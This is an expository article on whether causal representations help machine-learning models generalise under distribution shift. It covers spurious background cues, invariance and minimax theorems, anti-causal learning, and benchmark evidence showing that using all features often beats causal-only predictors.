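# Does causal structure in learned representations improve generalisation to new distributions?

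## Distribution shift, spurious correlation and causal models

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to predict well on data that follow a different pattern from its training data. Developers may train a model on one set of examples and then use it in another hospital, in another country, or a year later. The resulting difference in the data is called a distribution shift, and it often makes models less accurate. To address this, researchers who study cause and effect argue that a model should learn how its data are produced, because that knowledge should still hold when surface correlations break. Researchers disagree about whether it does hold in practice, and about whether a model can learn it from ordinary data at all.

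### Cows, birds and backgrounds

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-recognition service a photograph of a cow on an Alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". A likely explanation is that cows in the training photographs mostly stood on grass, so the service learned to treat grass as evidence of a cow.

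Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, designed an experiment to study this kind of failure. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. A standard image network trained in the usual way reached 97.3% average accuracy (weighted to match the training mix), but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, was only 60.0%.

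The usual way of training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is, ERM picks the model parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Under this formula, a bird and its background count equally if both help to predict the label. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images. Only 56 of the 4,795 images showed waterbirds on land, so they make up about 1% of the sum. Sagawa and colleagues' network classified those 56 correctly but still failed on new cases, which suggests it had memorised the exceptions.

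ERM has a strong guarantee when new data come from the training distribution. With enough independent examples, suitable algorithms approach the lowest achievable error, as Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. The guarantee no longer holds when the new data come from another domain, meaning a source with its own distribution. Beery and colleagues treated each location of their camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, as a domain. Their classifier had an error rate of 19.06% at its training sites and 41.04% at new sites, a shift gap of 22 points.

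Backgrounds explain only part of that gap. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, error fell at both the old and new sites, but it was still more than twice as high at the new ones (19.56% against 8.14%). A crop keeps some scenery, as well as the lighting and camera angle.

A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what caused it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, sorted animal photographs by background and tested CLIP, a family of models that learn by matching web images to captions. One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. But Wang and colleagues had chosen the groups based on where that same model failed, so some of the drop comes from the selection. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, masked regions of these photographs to see which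 ones determined another CLIP model's answers. Errors caused by the background were almost as common in the "easy" groups (6.23%) as in the "hard" ones (7.26%), and most mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar taken for a cheetah. Yet when they used an image editor to put objects from 33 classes on 20 different backgrounds, accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, hardly at all for some classes and by more than 50 points for others. Backgrounds do affect CLIP's accuracy, but the gap between two groups of photographs is a poor measure of how much.

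The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 vision models on images of objects pasted onto scenes that ranged from closely related to the object to wholly unrelated. Accuracy fell steadily as the scenes became less related, with a total drop of roughly 9 to 19 points. When six of the models were shown the scenes with no object, they named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

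Models also rely on misleading cues other than scenery. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 patterns of error from GPT-4o, a multimodal model. For example, it answers "rainy" for an image of an umbrella in sunshine, and identifies a person walking with ski poles as a skier. All 15 models they tested scored below chance on the original questions, but low scores were to be expected because the questions came from one model's mistakes. On newly generated images with the same cues, which are a fairer test, the best model scored 51.45%, whereas the 15 models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions.

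### What can shift

*Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022) defines a domain as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. This can be factored into the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, and the distribution of labels given an input, $P(Y \mid X)$. It can also be factored into the label frequencies, $P(Y)$, and the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(X \mid Y)$. A distribution shift can change any of these four factors.

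A shift in the inputs, often called covariate shift, changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y \mid X)$. For example, a wildlife camera that took pictures mostly by day might start taking them at night. The images look different, but any given image is as likely to show a coyote as it was before.

In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. For example, each camera site in Beery and colleagues' study had its own mix of species. Or suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a general practice where 1% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has about an 8% chance of having it. On a specialist ward where 20% have the disease, the chance is 69%. $P(X \mid Y)$ is the same in both places, but a predictor that learned $P(Y \mid X)$ in the practice would greatly underestimate the probability of disease in ward patients with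 the symptom.

The relation itself can also change, which people often call concept shift. In the pasted bird images, for example, water was strong evidence for a waterbird in training but much weaker evidence in the test. A spurious correlation is one that helps prediction in training but can weaken or reverse in another domain.

The survey by Sheth and colleagues also cites a distinction between correlation shift and diversity shift that cuts across these. In a correlation shift, the link between label and surroundings changes, as with the birds. In a diversity shift, the data take on a new style, as when a model trained on photographs of horses is tested on sketches and cartoons of them. A method may help with one kind of shift but not the other.

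### A causal model of a disease

The ward example shows why it is awkward to use probabilities alone. The symptom is unchanged, but it looks stable if we write down $P(X \mid Y)$ and unstable if we write down $P(Y \mid X)$. A structural causal model specifies which variables cause which, so we can use it to decide which description to prefer.

Take smoking history $R$, lung damage $Y$ and severity of cough $S$, all on convenient scales:

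$$R := N_R, \qquad Y := R + N_Y, \qquad S := c\,Y + N_S$$

The $N$ terms are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and represent everything the model leaves out. The sign $:=$ marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the equation cannot be reversed. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, here $R \to Y \to S$.

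An intervention changes the equations for one or more variables and leaves the others alone. If a hospital gives every patient a strong cough suppressant, the third equation becomes $S := N_S$, and lung damage stays the same. If a campaign reduces smoking, both lung damage and coughing fall. Correlations alone cannot show which intervention would reduce lung damage, since smoking and coughing both predict it. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of open umbrellas, which are good evidence of rain even though closing them does not stop it.

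When the target is damage $Y$, smoking is a causal feature, meaning an input that causes the target. The cough is an anti-causal feature, meaning an input that the target causes.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, mining might make people more likely to smoke and also damage their lungs directly. If the records leave out occupation, the lung damage associated with a given smoking history will differ between a mining town and a farming town, even though smoking causes damage in both. So a feature can be a cause of the target without having a stable statistical relation to it. Stability requires further assumptions, mainly that the equation for $Y$ stays fixed and that no hidden confounder affects the relation.

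"Spurious" describes how an association behaves from one domain to the next, whereas "causal" and "anti-causal" describe the direction of an arrow. Some symptoms predict a disease reliably in every domain, but other effects of the disease do not. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a model trained to spot collapsed lungs on chest images. The model picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert after they have made the diagnosis. The tube is a downstream effect of the disease, but it fails as a predictor for undiagnosed patients, who most need one. The backgrounds in the pasted-bird images are also effects, because Sagawa and colleagues chose each background according to the bird. They then intervened on that rule between training and test.

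### Pixels, words and clicks

In the lung example, somebody had already chosen the variables. A table of patient records has named columns, and a researcher can at least argue about which of them are causes. Most modern models start from rawer data. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, none of which stands for "beak" or "water". If the camera moves slightly, nearly all of the numbers change, though the bird stays the same. In a film review, the writer's opinion is spread across many words. A click log records which items a user chose from those the platform selected for display, but it has no column for the user's taste, which presumably caused the clicks.

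A model deals with this by computing a representation $z = g(x)$, a set of internal variables derived from the raw input $x$, and using it to make the prediction $h(z)$. In a neural network, $z$ is typically the list of activations in an inner layer. Causal representation learning, which Schölkopf and colleagues call a central problem for AI and causality, aims to make parts of $z$ correspond to real causal variables, such as the shape of the bird and the place where it stands. ERM does not ensure this, because many different choices of $z$ can predict the training labels equally well. The question of identifiability is therefore whether the available data and assumptions determine the hidden causal variables, up to harmless changes such as relabelling.

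A model can fail to make good use of a good representation. Bersch and colleagues studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines the evidence from them into one summary. In some of its errors, many patches still indicated the right object. A simple re-ranking step that went back to the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, measured on the same sample of images they had analysed. Whether causal structure in a representation improves generalisation therefore depends on both what $z$ contains and $h$, the step that uses the representation.

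### Stable, accurate, learnable

The claim that causal models "generalise better" often combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that a causal predictor is stable, that it is accurate in a new domain, and that it can be learned from the available data.

The lung model makes the difference between stability and accuracy easy to calculate. If $c = 1$ in the training hospital, the best prediction of damage from smoking alone is $R$, with a mean squared error of 1. Adding the cough changes the prediction to $(R+S)/2$ and halves the error. We can then apply both predictors, unchanged, in hospitals where the link between damage and cough is weaker.

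| Strength of the cough link, $c$ | Error with smoking only | Error with smoking and cough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training hospital) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0 (cough suppressed) | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Stability guarantees only that the smoking-only predictor's accuracy stays the same as $c$ changes. That predictor becomes the more accurate of the two only when $c$ drops below about 0.38, meaning the cough has lost more than 60% of its link to the disease. The cough is therefore worth keeping if milder shifts are expected.

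Backgrounds in photographs resemble the cough in this respect. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compared how well two models name an object with and without its surroundings. InternVL was more accurate with the scene in view (91%) than without it (76%), while LLaVA was less accurate with the scene (62%) than without it (71%). Context carries real information about the object, and removing it makes some models less accurate.

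A set of features can be stable even if some of them are not causes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, call a set of features $X_I$ invariant between two domains if $P(Y \mid X_I)$ is the same in both. In their toy model of skin cancer, with two groups of causes and two of symptoms, the causes form an invariant set. If one group of symptoms does not shift between the two patient populations, the causes together with those symptoms form another invariant set, which may well predict better. Even when the relation is invariant, the error rate can change, because the new domain may contain more of the hard cases.

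Records from one hospital contain a single value of $c$, so a learner cannot tell from them that $c$ could change. Records from two hospitals may show that the cough is unstable, but only if its link to the disease differs between them. Training domains usually do not determine which features are invariant, and Kostin and colleagues give this as one reason why plain ERM often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. Their other reason is that invariant features may predict weakly. A few labelled examples from the new domain help, but if two candidate predictors differ in error there by $\Delta$, one needs on the order of $1/\Delta$ such examples to exploit the difference reliably, however much data the old domain supplies.

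Measurement error can also make a model rely on non-causal features. Suppose some features cause the label and share a common cause with the non-causal features. According to *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), a correctly specified linear model then gives the non-causal features zero weight on average, so ordinary training finds the causal predictor. If the causal features are measured with error, the non-causal ones get some weight, because they carry information that the noisy measurements have lost.

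### Four views

Schölkopf and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the causal mechanisms behind its data should keep working when the data distribution changes, because most of those mechanisms will stay the same. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, conclude instead that practitioners might as well use every predictive feature, causal or not, because doing so gave better accuracy in both the training domain and new domains. A third group would keep the unstable features but weight them by the size of the shift they expect. A fourth view is that training on broad enough data produces causal structure without any special method.

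## The case that causal structure should generalise

Machine-learning researchers such as Bernhard Schölkopf and Yoshua Bengio argue for causal models based on how the world is structured. Statisticians such as Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen have proved theorems about prediction error that also support causal models. Both groups start from the observation that when data change, usually only part of the process that produced them has changed.

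### Independent mechanisms

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with records of altitude $A$ and average temperature $T$ from weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two datasets may look quite different because the stations are at different heights, but the physical process that makes high places cold is nearly the same in both countries. If we write the joint distribution as $P(A)\,P(T \mid A)$, only the first factor has to change between the countries. Writing it as $P(T)\,P(A \mid T)$ is equally valid mathematically, but then both factors change.

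For any number of variables, the causal version of this factorisation is

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ (its "parents" in the causal graph). Each factor describes one mechanism. The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that these mechanisms neither influence nor inform one another. "Influence" means that changing one mechanism leaves the rest as they were. "Inform" means that knowing one mechanism is no help in guessing another. Schölkopf and colleagues make this precise with data compression: if we write two mechanisms as strings of bits, they are independent when compressing them together saves no space over compressing them separately. The variables themselves can still be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are.

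From this principle they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal factors. In the lung model from the previous section ($R \to Y \to S$, for smoking, damage and cough), suppose we move to a town where smoking varies more, so that the variance of $R$ is 4 instead of 1. In the causal factorisation $P(R)\,P(Y \mid R)\,P(S \mid Y)$, only $P(R)$ changes. If we instead factorise backwards from the cough, as $P(S)\,P(Y \mid S)\,P(R \mid Y)$, all three factors change. The variance of $S$ rises from 3 to 6, the best estimate of damage from the cough goes from $0.67S$ to $0.83S$, and the best estimate of smoking from damage goes from $0.5Y$ to $0.8Y$.

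A model built from causal factors could therefore keep most of its parts. Suppose we sort altitude and temperature into ten bands each. $P(A)$ then has 9 free parameters and $P(T \mid A)$ has 90. When the altitudes change, the causal model needs new values for 9 parameters and the reversed model needs them for 99, so the causal model should need fewer new examples. Schölkopf and colleagues connect this with work by Bengio and others, which uses the idea that a causal model should adapt to an intervention faster than a purely predictive one. The size of the advantage depends on which factor changes, though. If the climate warms and $P(T \mid A)$ changes, the causal model needs 90 new values and has almost no advantage.

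Sparse mechanism shift is a hedged claim about the world ("small" changes, "usually"), and it depends on describing the world with the right variables. In another of their examples, a finger moves and a cube falls. Two positions change, but so do a great many pixels, and if the camera moves, every pixel may change. Researchers generally assume sparsity rather than test it. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026), for example, assumes that mechanisms shift independently and that any given mechanism differs between two contexts less than half the time. It also distinguishes shifts in the mechanisms from shifts observed in the data, which hidden confounders and the selection of cases can affect.

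### Why predictions from causes stay the same

The statisticians' argument needs only one mechanism to stay fixed, the one that produces the target. Suppose

$$Y := f(X_{\mathrm{PA}}, N_Y)$$

where $X_{\mathrm{PA}}$ are all the direct causes of $Y$, and the noise $N_Y$ is independent of them and has the same distribution in every domain. Other variables can change in any way at all. In domain $e$, the probability that $Y$ is at most $y$, for cases whose causes have the value $x$, is

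$$P^e(Y \le y \mid X_{\mathrm{PA}}=x)=P^e\big(f(x,N_Y)\le y \mid X_{\mathrm{PA}}=x\big)=P\big(f(x,N_Y)\le y\big)$$

The first step substitutes the equation for $Y$. The second drops the condition, because the noise is independent of the causes, and drops the $e$, because the noise has the same distribution in every domain. The right-hand side therefore doesn't depend on the domain, so the distribution of the target given all its direct causes is the same under any intervention on the other variables. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the result to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

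The distribution of $Y$ itself can still change. If fewer people smoke, average lung damage falls, but the expected damage for a given smoking history stays the same.

The proof no longer holds if we add an effect of $Y$ to the inputs. To infer lung damage from a cough, for example, we need to know how damage produces coughing, and a cough suppressant changes that. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen later used the result in reverse, looking for causes by testing which sets of inputs have an invariant relation to the target. Invariant risk minimisation, a training method for neural networks, applies a related idea to learned representations.

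### An example with two inputs

Take one cause $X_1$ and one effect $X_2$ of the target:

$$Y := X_1 + N, \qquad X_2 := Y + M$$

$X_1$, $N$ and $M$ are independent with mean 0. $X_1$ and $N$ have variance 1, and $M$ has variance $v$, which is 1 in training. This is the same lung model, except that the noise in the cough can change.

Least squares on both inputs gives the predictor $0.5X_1+0.5X_2$. Its error is

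$$Y-0.5X_1-0.5X_2 = 0.5N-0.5M$$

so the mean squared error is $0.25+0.25v$, which is 0.5 in training. The predictor that uses $X_1$ alone has the error $N$, with a mean square of 1 whatever $v$ is. If we carry both predictors unchanged into new domains, we get the following.

| Domain | Error with both inputs | Error with the cause only |
|---|---|---|
| Training, $v=1$ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $v=3$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
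| $v=9$ | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| $X_2 := -Y + M$, with $v=1$ | 3.50 | 1.00 |

The two-input model is better until the noise in $X_2$ has tripled, and its error grows without limit as the noise increases further. In the last row, a high value of $X_2$ is now evidence of a low $Y$, so the model adjusts its prediction in the wrong direction. Substituting the new equation gives an error of $X_1+1.5N-0.5M$, whose mean square is $1+2.25+0.25=3.5$.

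A shift in the cause harms neither model here. $X_1$ does not appear in $0.5N-0.5M$, so the two-input model's error stays at 0.5 however widely $X_1$ varies. Relying on an effect is risky only if the mechanism that produces the effect changes.

### The smallest worst-case error

Now suppose we have to choose one predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ in advance, and an opponent may then change $X_1$ and $X_2$ as much as they like while leaving the equation for $Y$ alone. The opponent could give $X_1$ a variance of $s^2$ and replace $X_2$ with pure noise of variance $t^2$. The error would be

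$$(1-a)^2s^2 + 1 + b^2t^2$$

The opponent can make the error arbitrarily large by raising $s$ if $a \neq 1$, or by raising $t$ if $b \neq 0$. The error stays bounded only when $a=1$ and $b=0$, where it is always 1. The causal predictor is therefore the unique minimax solution among linear predictors, meaning that it has the smallest worst-case error. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits Meinshausen with the general result that a linear causal predictor is the unique minimax solution under arbitrarily strong interventions on every variable except $Y$.

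Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, found that much less is enough if we do not ask for uniqueness. Write the target as $Y=f(X)+\xi$, where $\xi$ collects everything else that affects $Y$. The error of another predictor $g$ in a given domain is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,(f(X)-g(X))\big]$$

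The middle term is the same in all domains and equals the error of the causal function $f$. If the inputs are independent of $\xi$ in even one domain, the last term is zero there, and $g$ has an error of at least $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$. So no predictor has a lower worst-case error than $f$, even if the interventions are not especially strong.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a similar result by constructing an adversarial domain. Starting from any domain, they kept the joint distribution of $Y$ and the invariant inputs, and drew the remaining inputs independently. Those inputs then carry no information about $Y$, so a predictor that uses them can do no better than the best one that uses only the invariant inputs. The proof works for any set of inputs whose relation to $Y$ is invariant, whether or not they are causes.

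Sometimes an opponent changes the distribution. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, describe an insurer that sets premiums using a car's safety features and its colour, where both correlate with claims but only the safety features affect them. Drivers who can see their quotes have a reason to change both. Adding safety features lowers both the predicted and the actual risk, whereas choosing another colour lowers only the predicted risk. If the insurer uses only features that affect claims, drivers can't lower their premiums without also lowering their actual risk.

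A second advantage of the causal predictor is that it does not require a forecast of the shift. Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor tuned to an expected set of shifts does at least as well as the causal one in the worst case within that set, but can do worse if the real shift falls outside the set.

### What the proofs assume

The invariance result depends on these conditions:

1. The equation for $Y$, including the distribution of its noise, is the same in every domain. No intervention acts on $Y$ directly.
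2. The inputs include every direct cause of $Y$. A missing cause does no harm only if it is independent of the recorded ones and keeps its distribution, in which case it counts as noise.
3. No hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its causes, and $Y$ does not feed back into them.
4. Cases do not enter the data because of their value of $Y$ or of one of its effects.

The further claims need more:

5. For the error to be constant, the noise has to be additive and independent of the causes. Otherwise a new domain can contain more of the hard cases.
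6. For the causal predictor to have the smallest worst-case error, the possible shifts must be strong enough and must reach all the other inputs, or at least one of them must cut the link between the inputs and the rest of what affects $Y$.
7. For any of this to help in practice, someone has to know which inputs are the causes and has to have learned $f$ accurately over the range of inputs in the new domain.

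The absence of hidden confounding is probably the easiest condition to violate without noticing. Let $X := H + N_X$ and $Y := X + H + N_Y$, where $H$ is unobserved and $H$, $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are independent with variance 1. The best prediction of $Y$ from $X$ is $1.5X$. In a domain where $N_X$ has variance 3, it is $1.25X$, although $X$ affects $Y$ exactly as before. Predicting $Y$ with the true causal effect, $X$, gives a mean squared error of 2 in both domains. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) finds the same pattern in linear models with additive shifts. Hidden confounders break the invariance of the conditional distribution, but the error of the causal coefficients stays constant as long as there is no intervention on $Y$.

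If the equation for $Y$ changes, effects can be safer inputs than causes. Suppose a new treatment halves the harm from $X_1$ in the two-input example, so that $Y := 0.5X_1 + N$. The error of the cause-only predictor rises from 1 to 1.25. The error of the two-input model rises only from 0.5 to 0.56, because $X_2$ still reflects the actual value of $Y$, including the effect of the treatment.

Inputs outside the training range are a separate problem. A curve fitted to patients aged 20 to 60 could be badly wrong at 80, even if age is a cause of the outcome. Christiansen and colleagues prove that when interventions move the inputs beyond the training range, generalisation requires strong assumptions about the shape of $f$, for example that it continues in a straight line.

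Nobody can use the training data to check the assumption that the target's equation will hold in a new domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that one can prove anything worthwhile about unseen domains without an assumption of this kind.

### Stable effects

The minimax result selects only direct causes as predictors because it allows unlimited interventions on all the other variables. Real shifts often don't change how some effects depend on the target, as with the unshifted symptoms in the skin-cancer model. If the example had a third input, $X_3 := Y + \text{noise}$ of variance 1, and this equation held in every domain, predicting from $X_1$ and $X_3$ would give an error of 0.5 in every domain. The cause-only predictor's error is equally stable but twice as large.

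Kühne and colleagues study the general form of this, a set of inputs called the stable blanket. It contains the direct causes of $Y$, the effects of $Y$ that no shift reaches directly or through another shifted effect, and the other causes of those effects. They prove that in every domain, predicting $Y$ from this set gives an error no higher than predicting it from the direct causes alone. If shifts can be strong enough to make the excluded effects useless, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than one based on the stable blanket.

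They also built a case in which that condition fails. $Y$ is a coin toss, and one of its effects, $X_1$, equals $Y$ when a switch is off and differs from $Y$ with probability $p$ when the switch is on. How the switch is set varies between domains, so the stable blanket is empty and its predictor always outputs 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses $X_1$ has an error of at most $p(1-p)$ in every domain, which is 0.09 when $p=0.1$, so discarding $X_1$ increases the error even though $X_1$ is unstable. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) had already pointed out that using all the stable information is not always optimal in the worst case.

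Kühne and colleagues tested the idea on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured lamp and several sensors. The task was to predict a yes-or-no quantity derived from one sensor while an adversary chose among up to 49 settings that disturbed two other sensors. When the adversary had many settings to choose from, the predictor that used every variable did worst. A method that looked for invariant inputs in three training environments, without being told the causal graph, picked the lamp colour and two undisturbed sensors. It had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, except with the smallest sets of settings. Predicting from the lamp colour alone worked less well than predicting from sets of inputs that included those two sensors, even in the reference setting. The data are real, but the experimenters decided which sensors the adversary could disturb.

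All this matters for how strongly one can state the causal claim. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, presents a theorem that any learning algorithm with guaranteed OOD generalisation must encode causal structure. The proof treats any feature with an unchanging relation to the target as causal. But $X_3$ has an unchanging relation to $Y$ and is an effect of it. What the proof supports is a weaker conclusion, that guarantees of this kind require invariant features. (A separate theorem, about agents that must make good decisions under many shifts, reaches the causal conclusion by another route.)

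### Which way the arrow points

In many machine-learning tasks, none of the inputs cause the label. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the example of a handwritten digit in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. Someone intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image, so the label causes the pixels. If we predicted only from direct causes, we could not use any of the pixels, and the best remaining predictor would give every image the same answer. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalls that the group began this work with the intuition that causal mechanisms are invariant, and then noticed that many classifiers were predicting causes from effects.

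The principle of independent mechanisms still applies to such tasks, but it protects a different distribution. When the inputs cause the target, a change in $P(X)$ gives no reason to expect a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so the old predictor remains valid in principle. (With limited data it may still need refitting, since a simple model may fit well only where training inputs were common.) When the target causes the inputs, the stable part is $P(X \mid Y)$. If the label frequencies change to $P'(Y)$, Bayes' rule gives the new predictor:

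$$P'(Y \mid X)=\frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P'(Y)}{\sum_{y}P(X \mid y)\,P'(y)}$$

This is the calculation behind the specialist ward example. The causal knowledge here is that we may reuse $P(X \mid Y)$ but have to replace $P(Y)$.

A change in the inputs is harder to interpret when a model predicts a cause from its effect, such as a disease from a symptom. If more patients arrive with the symptom, more of them may have the disease, or something else may have begun to cause the symptom. The two explanations call for different corrections, and telling them apart using only unlabelled records requires further assumptions about the noise.

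In the pasted-bird images, the bird's shape and the background are both effects of the label. Shape is the safer feature because only the rule for backgrounds changed between training and test. For images, then, the causal argument mostly supports relying on effects whose relationship to the label stays stable across distributions.

The direction of causation also affects whether unlabelled data should help. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled inputs, which improve the estimate of $P(X)$. If $X$ causes $Y$, independence of mechanisms implies that $P(X)$ contains no information about $P(Y \mid X)$. For example, a thousand more smoking histories without lung scans would show how common each history is, but not what it does to the lungs. If $Y$ causes $X$, the inputs can be informative. Images of 1s and 7s tend to form separate clusters, so many unlabelled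 digits can reveal the gap where the boundary between them should go. According to *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019), when $Y$ causes $X$, $P(X)$ may share information with $P(Y \mid X)$, and in some cases provably does.

Schölkopf and colleagues tested this prediction in 2012 against other people's published experiments. Among 26 classification datasets, a semi-supervised method called self-training produced no significant improvement on the three they judged causal, but it helped on several of those where the target caused some inputs or shared a hidden cause with them. For regression, they sorted the datasets into causal and anti-causal before analysing them. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anti-causal datasets ($p=0.0156$) and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones ($p=0.65$).

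The pattern fits, but the evidence is weak. The sorting was subjective, there were few causal datasets, and failing to find an effect in nine of them does not show that there is none. There was also no direct test of whether the two groups differed. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for natural language processing.

### Error in a particular new domain

These theorems concern a causal predictor's largest error across a family of domains, which may occur in a domain that never arises. They do not guarantee that the predictor will be accurate in the domain where someone wants to use it. In the two-input example with $v=2$, the ordinary model has an error of 0.75, so a user facing that domain would be better off with it than with the causal model, even though the ordinary model lacks the guarantee.

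Even where the ordinary model fails badly, the causal one may still be far from the best available. A model fitted to data from the domain with $v=9$ would have an error of 0.9. Where $X_2$ has reversed, a refitted model would flip the sign of its coefficient on $X_2$ and get back to 0.5. The cause-only predictor is safe in that domain because it ignores $X_2$, but ignoring $X_2$ also makes its error twice that of the refitted model.

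The two-input model can still beat the causal predictor on average over domains. Suppose $X_2 := cY + M$, where $M$ has variance 1 and $c$ varies across domains around its training value of 1. If the variance of $c$ is $\sigma^2$, the two-input model's average error is $0.5+0.5\sigma^2$. This is lower than the causal predictor's error until $\sigma^2$ reaches 1, when domains where the link has vanished or reversed are fairly common. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a general version for models trained on several domains. If the link averages zero, the invariant predictor does at least as well on average as a model trained on the pooled data. Otherwise, the invariant predictor is guaranteed to do better only when the link varies enough.

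Experiments by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues came out the same way. They used measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 samples from normal yeast and 1,479 from yeast with a single gene deleted. The task was to predict one gene's activity from the others after a deletion that was not in the training data. In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and ordinary regression on the pooled data worked well. In 269 others it was not a cause, and a method that searched for invariant inputs made fewer severe mistakes than pooling. The researchers had made these 269 difficult on purpose by picking cases where the deleted gene correlated strongly with the target, but predicting the target's average and ignoring every other gene also did comparatively well on them. On the School dataset, a standard benchmark for learning across related tasks, the invariant method did about as well as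 pooling, perhaps because the tasks did not differ very much.

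## The case for using every predictive feature

The theorems favouring causal predictors assume that the data include the right variables and that the target's equation stays fixed. Nastl and Hardt tested whether ordinary tabular data meet those assumptions well enough for causal predictors to be worth using. For each of 16 prediction tasks, they trained models on different sets of columns from the same table.

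### Sixteen tasks and a sorting rule

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). Each has a yes-or-no target and a natural division into domains. One task is to predict whether a worker earns more than $56,000, with New England as the new domain. Another is to predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital, with patients on Medicare as the new domain. Gardner and colleagues kept only datasets on which well-tuned ordinary models lost accuracy in the new domain. The losses ranged from 1.25 points for income to 34.49 points for ASSISTments, which uses data from an online learning tool and has new schools as the new domain. Nastl and Hardt added two tasks from earlier work, on health-care use and poverty.

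They then sorted the features of every task, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. In the diabetes task the training domain is white respondents to a US health survey and the new domain is everyone else. Its 25 features include these groups:

| Group | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (4 features) | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
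| Arguably causal (17, including those 4) | Also admits features that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may affect them too | Obesity, diet, exercise, income |
| Anti-causal (6) | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, health insurance |

Obesity is only "arguably" causal because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. Marital status counts as causal because research has linked marital stress to diabetes.

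Nastl and Hardt trained models on the causal features, on the arguably causal features and on all features. They used 23 learning methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains and 12 on the other eight. They tried 50 settings of each method, which makes 42,000 models across the three feature sets. They picked the best settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domain, so the new domain did not influence the choice.

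### What the models scored

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the training domain and the new one. Models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well as models that used the smaller causal set in every task. In seven tasks, models that used only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

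The causal features did no better on stability, the benefit the theory most directly predicts. In seven tasks, the shift gap was significantly smaller with all features than with the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller gap only for hospital mortality, where their models predicted the majority label, so their accuracy matched the share of patients with that label. The gap with all features was indistinguishable from the gap with the arguably causal features in 15 of the 16 tasks.

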